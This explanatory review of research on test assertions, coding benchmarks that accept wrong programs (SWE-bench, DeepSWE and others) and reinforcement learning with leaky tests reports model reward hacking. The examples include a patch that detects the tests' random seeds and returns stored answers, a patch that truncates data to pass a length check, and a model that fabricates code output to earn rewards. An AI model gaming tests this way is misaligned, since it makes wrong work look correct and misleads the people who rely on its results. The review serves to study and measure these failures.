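| Project | Assertions | Correlation, random sets of tests | Correlation, all tests kept | Kills that needed an assertion |
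|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFreeChart | 9,177 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 66% |
| Commons Lang | 13,099 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 73% |
| Urban Airship client | 1,051 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 28% |
| lambdaj | 741 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 35% |
| Asterisk-Java | 633 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 65% |

The correlations measure how consistently the mutation score rose with the number of assertions, not how much it rose. In the Urban Airship client, the correlation was 0.95, but tests with no assertions killed 72% as many mutants as tests with them, because those mutants crashed the program. Some increase is also almost inevitable, because adding correct assertions never makes tests catch fewer mutants.

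In a third experiment, Zhang and Mesbah sorted the tests into three groups by number of assertions. In JFreeChart, the groups averaged 0.9, 2.5 and 9.1 assertions per test. Among sets with the same number of tests, those from the third group killed the most mutants. However, Zhang and Mesbah did not hold coverage constant, and tests with more assertions may also run more of the program.

They treated every mutant that a project's full test suite missed as equivalent and left it out of the scores. In JFreeChart, this removed about two-thirds of the 34,635 mutants. The exclusion doesn't affect the correlations, because it raises all of a project's scores by the same factor. But it means the full suite scores 100% by definition, so the experiments can't show whether adding new assertions to it would help.

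Zhang and Mesbah also measured checked coverage, which they call *assertion coverage*. Its rank correlation with the mutation score was 0.88 to 0.91. Among suites with about the same checked coverage, statement coverage still had a rank correlation of 0.50 to 0.76 with the mutation score, but its correlation with the share of mutants that only assertions could kill was 0.01 to 0.63. This suggests that running more code without checking it mainly helps to catch crashes. However, the researchers raised checked coverage by adding tests, so part of its correlation with the mutation score may come from the number of tests.

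### Which assertions catch more?

To compare kinds of assertions, Zhang and Mesbah kept all of JFreeChart's tests but only 100 random assertions of one kind at a time. Assertions about true-or-false values and about objects did equally well. Assertions about numbers gave a mutation score 4.7 percentage points lower, and assertions about text gave a score another 1.6 points below that.

True-or-false values carry little information, but they may have done so well partly because a single true-or-false assertion can check whether two whole objects are equal. JFreeChart has a test of this kind of comparison with 114 assertions. The ranking may therefore depend on what JFreeChart's developers chose to check and may not hold for other projects.

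The researchers also sorted assertions by the JUnit method they call. Assertions that a value is true or false did one to two points better than those that compare two values or check for null. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which of the other two types did worse.

The largest difference was between assertions written by developers and those from Randoop, a tool that generates random tests for Java. Suites with 100 developer-written assertions killed many mutants, while suites with 100 generated ones killed hardly any, and the pattern was the same with 500. Randoop also generates its own inputs, which may partly explain the weak results.

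### Do programs with more assertions have fewer bugs?

*Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball, 2006) studied two commercial components at Microsoft whose developers used assertions systematically. Files with a higher density of assertions had a slightly lower density of faults. Density adjusts for a file's length, but not for who wrote the file or how difficult its task is.

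Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues (2015), in *Assert Use in GitHub Projects*, looked for the same relationship in 69 popular C and C++ projects with 35 million lines of code. They left out test files. They counted a method's bugs by searching the project's history for changes described with words such as "bug" or "fix". Their statistical model also accounted for how many lines developers had added to the method and how many developers had worked on it.

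Each additional assertion was associated with about 8% lower odds that a method had ever had a bug. The number of developers explained about 109 times as much of the variation as assertions did according to the paper's table, though its text suggests about ten times.

Among methods with at least one assertion and one bug, the number of assertions had almost no overall association with the number of bugs. But when more developers than the median had worked on a method, each additional assertion was associated with about 5% fewer bugs. Casalnuovo and colleagues suggest assertions may help developers communicate their assumptions to one another.

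They conclude that the first assertion in a method matters and later ones hardly matter. But their model of whether a method had any bugs uses the total number of assertions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the first assertion.

It is also unclear whether the assertions prevented the bugs. Developers who added assertions to a method had usually made a larger share of its changes and had more experience with it than those who didn't. The bug model includes neither factor, so methods with assertions may have had fewer bugs because their developers knew the code better.

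Assertions could also look less useful than they are because developers often add them in response to a bug they have just found. In one fix for the database system MySQL, the developer made the program restart a transaction and added an assertion that the restart had worked. Casalnuovo and colleagues read 96 bug-fixing changes from MySQL and Linux that included assertions, and could connect the assertion to the fix in 48 of them.

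In *Assert use and defectiveness in industrial code*, Hall, Shippey and colleagues tried to confirm or refute this finding by analysing the test classes of two industrial Java systems. But Casalnuovo and colleagues had excluded test files, so a result for test classes can't show whether assertions in production code prevent bugs.

### Why the correlation turned negative

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) had language models write tests for 100 Python classes. They used four prompts with each of ten model configurations, such as GPT-5.2 with and without extra reasoning. This produced 4,000 test suites, of which 2,099 worked well enough to complete mutation testing.

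Among the suites that worked, the mutation score had a correlation of −0.27 with the number of assertions, −0.31 with the number of tests and only 0.11 with line coverage. The last figure is unsurprising, because at least half of the suites for every combination of model and prompt reached 100% coverage, leaving little variation. In Zhang and Mesbah's samples from JFreeChart, by contrast, average statement coverage ranged from 15% to 47%.

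The negative correlation with assertions probably comes from pooling different classes. Zhang and Mesbah compared samples from one project's test suite and ran every sample against the same mutants. Al-Ahmad and colleagues pooled suites for many classes, each with its own mutants. A complicated class may need many assertions and still have more mutants that are hard or impossible to kill.

Suppose two suites for a simple class have 10 and 20 assertions and kill 95% and 97% of its mutants. Two suites for a complicated class have 40 and 60 assertions and kill 85% and 88%. Within each class, the suite with more assertions kills a higher percentage of mutants. But if you pool all four suites, the correlation between number of assertions and percentage of mutants killed is negative.

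The study's own data support this explanation. Al-Ahmad and colleagues compared each model with and without extra reasoning on the classes where both versions produced working tests. The table sorts each pair by the average number of assertions per suite:

| Model | Shared classes | Version with fewer assertions | Version with more assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41 | 20.8 assertions, 91.9% killed | 24.9 assertions, 93.3% killed |
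| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 23.7 assertions, 92.3% killed | 30.6 assertions, 93.0% killed |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 55.3 assertions, 96.6% killed | 60.0 assertions, 97.6% killed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52 | 40.1 assertions, 93.2% killed | 73.5 assertions, 94.3% killed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 60.4 assertions, 94.5% killed | 66.6 assertions, 94.6% killed |

In all five pairs, the version with more assertions killed slightly more mutants, although the differences for DeepSeek and Sonnet could easily be due to chance. The versions also differ in their reasoning and often in their number of tests, so the extra assertions may not be the cause. Even if they are, the gains are small. Claude Opus wrote 33 more assertions per class but improved by only 1.2 percentage points.

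Differences between the models don't seem to explain the negative correlation either. With the prompt that Al-Ahmad and colleagues designed, configurations that averaged more assertions also tended to have higher average mutation scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.76 across the ten configurations. These averages cover different sets of classes, because each configuration produced working tests for different ones.

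For the same reason, it is hard to compare the models with people. The human-written suites averaged 35 assertions, more than those by GPT-5.2 or Gemini, but killed only 88% of mutants. They worked for 82 of the 100 classes, more than any model's suites did with that prompt, so those 82 may include harder classes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Test suite effectiveness metric evaluation* that earlier comparisons of ways to measure test suites reached different and even contradictory conclusions.

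### Many assertions kill nothing

Counting assertions gives them all the same weight, but they differ greatly in what they catch. In their work on surviving mutants, Du and colleagues also counted how many mutants each existing assertion killed. Many assertions killed none, while others in the same test killed a lot.

Commons Validator, a Java library that checks the format of data such as internet addresses, contains an extreme case. One of its tests has 472 assertions and is more than 500 lines long. The test kills many mutants, but only 28 of its assertions (6%) contribute to the mutation score.

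Those 444 assertions may still be useful. A JUnit test normally stops at the first assertion that fails, so a later one may not be credited with a mutant it would also have caught. Some may also catch real mistakes that the mutants don't represent, such as mishandling an unusual address.

But the same project lacked assertions elsewhere. Its tests missed 210 of the mutants they executed. Du and colleagues found that new assertions in existing tests could kill 40 of these, and that 24 well-chosen ones would be enough. In JFreeChart, each well-chosen new assertion could kill an average of 6.2 surviving mutants, compared with 1.3 in Commons CLI. How much another assertion helps therefore depends on what the tests already check.

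### When the count becomes a target

Zhang and Mesbah's experiment with all the tests in place does support a causal claim. They chose at random which assertions to remove, so the loss of assertions is the best explanation for the lower scores. But developers had written those assertions to check something, and assertions added only to increase the count may not raise the scores.

The test of the `Calculation` class shows how easy it is to increase the count. Its single assertion, that the total is even after adding 6, kills two of the four non-equivalent mutants. This version has three assertions:

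```python
def test_calculation():
    c = Calculation()
    c.add(6)
    result = c.is_even()
    assert c is not None
    assert result == result
    assert result in (True, False)
```

It kills none of the four mutants, because the first two assertions can't fail here and the third accepts both possible answers. Coverage is still 100%, and the number of assertions has tripled.

If a company required five assertions per test, or a training process rewarded a model for writing more of them, assertions like these would be the easiest way to comply. The correlation that Zhang and Mesbah found could then weaken or disappear. None of these studies tested this argument, because none made the number of assertions a target. In the study of Python classes, the researchers even instructed the models to avoid trivial assertions.

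Some evidence points in this direction. The Randoop results show that a tool can generate many assertions that catch very little, even when nobody has asked it to maximise the count. Language models also sometimes write empty assertions without that incentive, as in the placeholder tests that Shi and colleagues had to exclude.

Zhang and Mesbah suggest that the number of assertions and checked coverage might be sufficient criteria for judging a test suite. Their data support this only for comparing samples of one project's existing tests. A different project could have just as many assertions, all of which can never fail.

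## How often do coding benchmarks and training sets accept wrong programs?

Estimates vary widely, even for the same benchmark. DeepSWE is a 2026 set of 113 programming tasks for AI agents. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 43.5% of passing programs on DeepSWE are wrong, while *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) estimates 0.9%. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies identified wrong programs.

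### How tests become a verdict

In a coding task, a language model writes a program from an instruction, and the program counts as correct if it passes every test. A model's benchmark score is the share of tasks it solves. Developers also use the test results in training, either as a reward or to choose which examples a model learns from. A false positive, meaning a wrong program that passes every test, therefore inflates a benchmark score or reinforces wrong code in training.

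Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers resolved with a fix and some tests. Their fix is the reference solution. An agent receives the issue and the project as it was before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark applies the patch and runs the developers' tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected with the help of 93 developers.

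*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen language models, describes how to produce such tasks automatically for training. The tests for each task must fail on the project before the fix and pass after it. This shows that the tests can distinguish those two versions, but they may still accept other wrong programs that an agent could write.

### Exact answers on too few inputs

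In small tasks, a model writes a single function, and the tests usually compare its exact output with the correct one for a few inputs. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best

def test_largest():
    assert largest([3, 8, 5]) == 8
    assert largest([4]) == 4
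```

The function incorrectly returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. Both assertions are as strict as possible, but the function happens to be correct on the inputs they use, so only a new input can reveal the mistake.

*EvalPlus* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that coding benchmarks accept wrong programs. It added tests to HumanEval and MBPP, two popular benchmarks of small Python functions, by using language models and automatically changing existing inputs. According to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the new versions had up to 80 times more tests and showed that the original tests were insufficient. When the original tests already compare exact outputs, any wrong program that only the new tests catch had passed because the original tests lacked the inputs that expose its error.

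Tasks involving whole projects can have this problem too, and their assertions may also check only part of the result. In one DeepSWE task, a test compares only the lengths of two pieces of compressed data. Yao and colleagues found a patch that passed by cutting the end off valid data to make it shorter, which left it in an invalid format. A test that decompressed the data would have caught this using the same input.

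### Tests that exist but don't run

SWE-bench tests a patch by running only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) also ran all the other tests on 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test that the reference solution passed, after the researchers excluded unreliable tests and tests of coding style. The agents' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

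In one Django task, for example, a patch changed how the program encodes session data, and an existing function could no longer decode it. The project already had a test of that function, so catching the fault required no new input or assertion.

Wang and colleagues also built a tool called PatchDiff, which asks a language model for tests that pass on one of two patches and fail on the other. It found that 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference solution. But a difference is not always a mistake. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51, mostly because the issue didn't specify the behaviour that differed.

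They estimate from this sample and the developers' test results that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which raised the agents' scores by 6.4 points on average. The true share could be higher because the estimate includes only patches that were certainly wrong.

### Tests written to reject wrong variants

Researchers can also add tests to the benchmark itself, rather than testing one agent's patch at a time. *UTBoost* (2025) did this with tests written by a language model and identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were insufficient. It also found errors in how the benchmark's software reads test results.

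Yu and colleagues went further by writing tests against plausible wrong solutions. Their method, SWE-ABS, works in four steps:

1. A language model writes new tests from the issue, the reference solution and the original tests. It then loosens any that demand incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message. The reference solution must pass them all.
2. A tool finds the lines that the reference solution changed and the nearby lines connected to them by data or control dependences. The model adds tests for any of these lines that no test runs.
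3. The model writes variants of the reference solution that contain subtle mistakes but still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each variant concerns the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference.
4. If a wrong variant also passes the tests from the first two steps, the model writes another test to reject it.

Yu and colleagues ran the stronger tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), and at least one patch failed in 251 of the 500 tasks. The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105 of the same patches.

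Most of the effect came from the first step, which exposed at least one wrong patch in each of 190 tasks. Adding tests for unexecuted lines raised the number of tasks to 198, and adding tests against wrong variants raised it to 251. Running more of the changed code therefore helped much less than looking for mistakes the tests would accept.

Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that 53 had new tests that were too strict because they required behaviour specific to the reference solution. The figures above come from corrected tests. If you leave out those 53 tasks instead, the share of rejected patches is 15.2% and the average drop is 11.2 points.

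Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which are harder for agents, the average drop was 16.5 points.

### Which differences count as mistakes?

Yao and colleagues audit each passing program separately. Their tool, TestJack, uses an AI agent that divides the instruction into requirements and looks for any that the program may violate without failing a test. For each suspected violation, the agent writes a new test that the reference solution must pass and the program must fail. A second agent then decides whether the instruction requires the behaviour being tested.

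They applied this to 4,487 passing programs by recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

| Benchmark | Passing programs | Judged wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| Total | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% |

DeepSWE accounts for most of the total, and without it the share is 18.6%. The two highest rates are for benchmarks whose creators wrote new tests to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones, although the SWE-Marathon figure comes from only two tasks.

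TestJack's 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified is well below the 19.8% that Yu and colleagues found. TestJack's programs came from a single newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while Yu and colleagues used patches from 30 agents. The methods also give different results on the same programs. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, SWE-ABS rejected 8.5% of passing programs, while TestJack rejected 43%. A version of TestJack that reuses tests from one program on all other programs for the same task rejected 64%. TestJack's full audit rejected only about half of the programs that SWE-ABS rejected, and about half of those that the reused tests rejected.

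Auditors also have to decide what to do when an instruction is unclear. In one DeepSWE task, a monitoring program reports a recovery after a certain number of successful checks in a row. The instruction doesn't specify whether the counter should reset to zero before or after this report. In a test that required two successful checks, the reference solution reported 0 and all seven passing programs reported 2. Yao and colleagues don't count this as a mistake, because they excuse a violation if the instruction never states the requirement and more than half of the models violate it. They acknowledge that this rule may also excuse mistakes that many models make.

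Rajan set a stricter standard for calling a program wrong. He compared 1,344 passing patches by five leading models with the reference solutions for a slightly later version of DeepSWE. Of these patches, 542 (40%) gave a different result from the reference solution on something the instruction states. But two models that reviewed the differences agreed on only 47 wrong patches. A stricter review, also by a model, confirmed 12 of the 47 (0.9% of all 1,344 patches), judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided.

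The 40% is close to the 43.5% that Yao and colleagues call wrong, so the two audits may have found similar differences but disagreed about which ones matter. The comparison is imperfect because the patches differed and Rajan left out tasks already fixed or excluded. He also calls his count a lower bound. Models made the individual judgements in both audits, so we can't tell from these audits which rate is closer to what a human expert would find.

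### Wrong fixes in training data

SWE-agent-LM-32B is an open language model for fixing software. Its developers trained it on 5,016 *trajectories*, which are records of an agent's actions during a task. They kept a trajectory only if its patch passed the tests, so any wrong patch that passed became an example for the model to imitate.

In the November 2026 version of his audit, Rajan examined 873 of these patches, each for a different task. He left out patches identical to the reference solution. For each task, a model wrote a script that ran both versions on 6 to 12 inputs and noted which inputs the issue described. The results depend greatly on what you count:

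- 530 patches (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on at least one input.
- 169 (19.4%) differed on a case that the issue describes.
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes, according to a model that reviewed those 169.

The reviewing model classified another 91 differences as harmless, such as changes in ordering or formatting, and 18 as unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch matched the issue description more closely than the reference solution did.

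Rajan used similar methods on two other public training sets:

| Training data | Patches compared | Differed on a case in the issue | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 873 | 169 (19.4%) | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 81 (16.7%) | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | – | 9 (2.3%) |

The last rate may be lower partly because Rajan required several models to agree before calling a patch wrong. It is also imprecise because it is based on only nine cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2% to 4.4%.

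No person checked any of these judgements. For the SWE-agent-LM-32B data, a second model classified 56 of the same 60 patches as wrong, along with 32 others. The rate is therefore 6.4% if you count only the patches that both models classified as wrong, and 10.5% if you count those that either did. A later search of the remaining trajectories brought the total to 324 wrong fixes among the 5,016.

Some of the patches are obviously wrong. One restores only 400 of the 589 lexers that a program should load (lexers are tools that split code into its basic parts). Another checks for the random seeds that the tests use and returns answers from a stored table.

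These rates describe patches that agents wrote while trying to pass. When Rajan instead asked a model to find patches that pass the tests but behave differently from the reference, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 57.8%.

### Missing inputs or missing checks?

The rates for whole projects don't separate missing inputs from missing checks. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the patches that their tests rejected and found that 47 had logic errors and 35 were incomplete fixes. These categories describe what was wrong with the patches, not why the original tests missed it. The 26 tasks that *UTBoost* identified don't reveal the cause either. Individual cases show it more clearly.

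Several wrong programs are accepted because the tests lack the inputs that would expose them. In a Django task from SWE-ABS, a program must pass a database password to another program as text. The reference solution converts the password to text, but the original test uses only a password that is already text. Although the test compares the result exactly, 25 patches without the conversion passed. They fail a test that uses a number as the password.

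Wang and colleagues describe a similar case in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. When automatic evaluation was off, SymPy wrongly rejected points with ordinary coordinates because it misclassified the coordinates as imaginary. One patch skipped the check whenever automatic evaluation was off. This fixed the reported bug but also let through points with imaginary coordinates, which the benchmark's tests didn't cover.

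Yao and colleagues found a patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, that always reports one conflict when it can't move a user's notes. The test contains exactly one conflict, so the patch passes, but the same assertion would fail if there were two. Catching Rajan's patch with the stored answers also requires new inputs, in this case different random seeds.

The shortened compressed data is a clear example of a missing check, because the test has the wrong output but checks only its length.

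In other cases, the tests never run the relevant code. One SWE-bench Pro task is to make Navidrome, a music server, store the location of each album's images in its database. The test asserts only that the program finds an image called `cover.jpg`. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a patch that finds the image but never creates the database column for its location. The benchmark's tests executed 6.7% of the lines that the patch added. The project's own database tests would have failed, but the benchmark didn't run them. Rajan found two tasks in Open-SWE-Traces whose tests check only unrelated changes that the developers made at the same time, so a patch can pass without addressing the issue.

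The researchers chose most of these cases as illustrations, so counting them wouldn't show which cause is more common. To find out, someone could run each wrong patch and its reference solution on the original tests and compare their internal states and outputs, as Xu and Tao did for ten mutants.

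## What does training on tests that accept wrong programs do to a model?

A wrong program that passes the tests earns the same reward as a correct one, so training makes the model more likely to write both. The harm depends mainly on whether the model can repeat the same mistake across many tasks. In experiments with artificial grading errors, a model rewarded for one repeatable mistake lost its ability to do simple sums. A controlled experiment with ordinary coding tests found almost no loss of ability, but it used small models and short training runs.

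### How a wrong program earns a reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. For code, a standard reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this reward for an ideal set of tests, but developers must use the tests they have.

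A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several programs for the same task and compares their rewards. The *advantage* of program *i* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Training makes a program more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

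Suppose a model writes eight versions of `largest`, the function that should return the largest number in a list. Two are correct. Another two wrongly return 0 for a list of only negative numbers, but pass because the tests contain no such list. The other four fail. Each version that passes gets a reward of 1 and each that fails gets 0, so the mean and the standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. If the developer adds a test with a list of only negative numbers, just the two correct versions pass, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.43.

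| Programs | Advantage with the original tests | Advantage with the added test |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct | +1 | +1.73 |
| Two wrong but passing | +1 | −0.58 |
| Four failing | −1 | −0.58 |

With the original tests, the two wrong programs that pass get the same reward as the correct ones. With the added test, training discourages those two programs instead of reinforcing them, and it reinforces the correct ones more strongly.

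The problem is worse if the model finds no correct solution. If two wrong programs pass and the other six fail, each wrong program that passes gets an advantage of +1.73. With the added test, all eight would fail, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight pass, even if some are wrong. A false positive therefore has the most influence when few other programs pass.

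### Random errors mostly average out

Much of the research on faulty rewards studies random errors, where the same program might pass on one attempt and fail on the next. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversed all the test results for a group of programs with probability *p*, making a new random choice each time. A reversal changes every advantage A to −A, so the average is

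(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

With *p* = 20% and the stricter tests for `largest`, the correct programs average +1.04 and the wrong ones −0.35. Training still pushes in the right direction, but more weakly. (This ignores GRPO's limits on the size of each update.) By contrast, a program that returns 0 for negative lists passes the original tests every time, so more attempts don't average the error out.

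Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on MBPP, a benchmark of small Python functions. With correct rewards, the model scored 0.890 on 90 other problems. Its score was less than 1 point lower when rewards were reversed in up to 20% of groups, 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. These estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

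Reversing the results of individual programs seemed to do more harm than reversing those of whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best scores averaged 0.864 with individual reversals and 0.891 with group reversals, although the first average comes from only two runs. Reversing one program's result can rank that program above a better one, while reversing a whole group's results leaves the average ranking intact.

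*Rate or Fate?* (2026) also studied random errors in rewards for code, using a model with 3 billion parameters. Its theory relies on a single number:

J = share of correct programs accepted − share of wrong programs accepted.

Training should improve the model if J is above 0, have no effect at 0 and make the model worse below 0. Tests that accept every correct program and 30% of wrong ones have a J of 0.7, so this theory predicts slower learning but no collapse.

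J doesn't fully explain the results, even for random errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, compares two results from these experiments, both with J = 0.3. The model solved 14.6% of problems when most errors were acceptances of wrong programs and 16.0% when most were rejections of correct ones. With correct rewards, it solved 20.8%.

### Errors that a model can learn to repeat

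In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested grading errors that follow a pattern. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a grader can easily check, and made the grader accept certain wrong answers.

Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which the grader accepted any response that contained a particular word. The model reached 85.6% accuracy with correct grading, but it stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python".

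The difference came from what the model learned along with each word. With "Certainly", it mostly reasoned correctly and just put the word at the start, but it soon earned full reward on almost every attempt, which left little to learn from. With "python", it wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. Training reinforced this habit until the model nearly stopped solving the sums.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses with a given feature would have under correct grading. Rewarding a feature that was common from the start led to collapse if its conditional advantage was negative and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare features with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they could affect training.

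The grader's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In another experiment, accuracy stalled when the grader accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one. When the grader accepted them on only one side, it made fewer errors at first, but the model ended up worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest this is because the one-sided errors pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

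Using a correct grader for one step in every ten mostly cured the plateaus, but preventing a collapse took one step in every two.

These results may not carry over to coding tests. The word "python" earned a reward on every sum, so the model needed to learn only one habit. In `largest`, starting from 0 earns an undeserved reward only because that task's tests have a gap, and on another task the same mistake may fail or make no sense. Egashira and colleagues leave code to future work.

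### A direct test with coding tasks

Rajan found many coding tasks whose tests accept wrong programs, and proposed training models on repaired and unrepaired versions of the tests with the same amount of computing power. Zhang (2026) ran this experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Before the main runs, Zhang set the central question, the number of runs and how large a loss would count as important.

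Zhang trained the main model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, with GRPO for 400 steps on 250 MBPP tasks, in groups of eight programs. In five runs, the reward came from the original tests, about three per task. Another five runs replaced those with the extra tests in MBPP+, about 105 per task.

Zhang then scored the models on 292 other tasks, using only the extra tests. The models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained on the original tests, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The upper bound for the loss from using the original tests was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set.

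The original tests made training look more successful, raising the average reward by 8.37 points. About 15% of the programs they accepted failed the extra tests, but some of those programs were correct and failed because the extra tests also contain errors. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong programs (95% confidence interval: 36.4% to 60.5%).

Zhang could predict which tasks would produce these cases. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task. Zhang defined a task's *leakiness* as the share that failed the extra tests among the programs that passed the original ones. Leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of programs rewarded during training that failed the extra tests. On tasks with any measured leakiness, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

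The same pattern appeared in two other model families:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with leakiness | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Suspected false positives confirmed as wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

(Zhang checked the cases from the Llama model least thoroughly, so its higher share may not reflect a real difference.)

The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed almost flat as the main model trained, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. It should have grown if the model had learned to exploit the weak tests. The untrained models already made most of the characteristic mistakes that the original tests later rewarded. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the models already made and did not teach them new ones.

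### Little harm, or too small a test?

Ordinary false positives may do little damage because each is specific to one task. In 11.9% of the groups where any program passed, all the passing programs failed the extra tests, so all the positive reinforcement went to suspected false positives. The models still improved on other tasks, where the same mistakes would usually go unrewarded. Gupta and Joshi take this view, placing Zhang's false positives among errors that a model can't exploit.

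Alternatively, the experiment may have been too small to show the harm. Training on either set of tests improved the main model by only about 2 points across the 292 tasks, and the results can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which is more than a third of that gain. The tasks were also short functions, which offer fewer ways to do only part of the job than a change to a large project. Zhang says the results do not extend to larger models or longer tasks.

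Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for longer, 800 steps, with three runs for each set of tests, and found no growth in the share of groups where every passing program was a suspected false positive. This is fairly good evidence against growth for DeepSeek, but for Llama the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points. These runs used the same 250 training tasks, so they don't show what would happen with other tasks.

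Results were also mixed on 47 leaky tasks outside the training set. The main model did 1.60 points worse after training on the original tests, but DeepSeek did 1.39 points better. Zhang treats these comparisons as exploratory.

Zhang's experiment also provides little evidence about weak assertions, because the original and extra tests both compare a program's output with an expected result and differ mainly in their inputs. A program that passes the original tests must therefore produce the right output for at least a few inputs.

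Weak assertions could be more harmful. If many tests checked only that a function returns something, a model could earn rewards by always returning an empty object. This would be closer to the "python" experiment, because the same shortcut would work on almost every task. None of these studies tested this possibility.

### Evidence from larger models and whole projects

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to fix issues in real software projects. They first used 3,606 tasks from R2E-Gym, a public training set, with the original issue descriptions and tests. After this training, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B improved from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

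They then audited a larger pool of tasks from R2E-Gym and two other sources. For 30% of the tasks, the tests gave full reward to a plausible wrong patch. After training on a selected and improved set, the same model reached 65.0%, and a version with 9 billion parameters improved from 56.2% to 65.7%.

The smaller model gained 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified when trained without repaired tests and 17.6 points when trained with them. The two runs used different tasks, so the extra three points don't measure the effect of better tests. On the first version of SWE-bench Pro, the model scored 38.3% after either kind of training.

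Liu and colleagues also ran controlled comparisons in which only the training data changed. Selecting better tasks and strengthening weak tests both improved performance on tasks outside the training set. As in Zhang's experiment, stricter tests made the model look less successful during training. But here they also improved its ability, which suggests that Zhang's result may not hold for larger models and longer tasks. Part of the benefit may have come from training on more tasks, because strengthening the tests let Liu and colleagues keep tasks they would otherwise have discarded.

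Benchmark scores may also understate the harm, because the tests in SWE-bench Verified accept wrong patches too. If a model learns to write incomplete fixes because weak tests reward them, those fixes could also pass the benchmark.

*The Verification Horizon* reports that filtering the training tasks improved an internal Qwen model on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The filter removed tasks with unclear instructions as well as those whose tests did not match the instructions, so the improvement can't be credited only to removing false positives.

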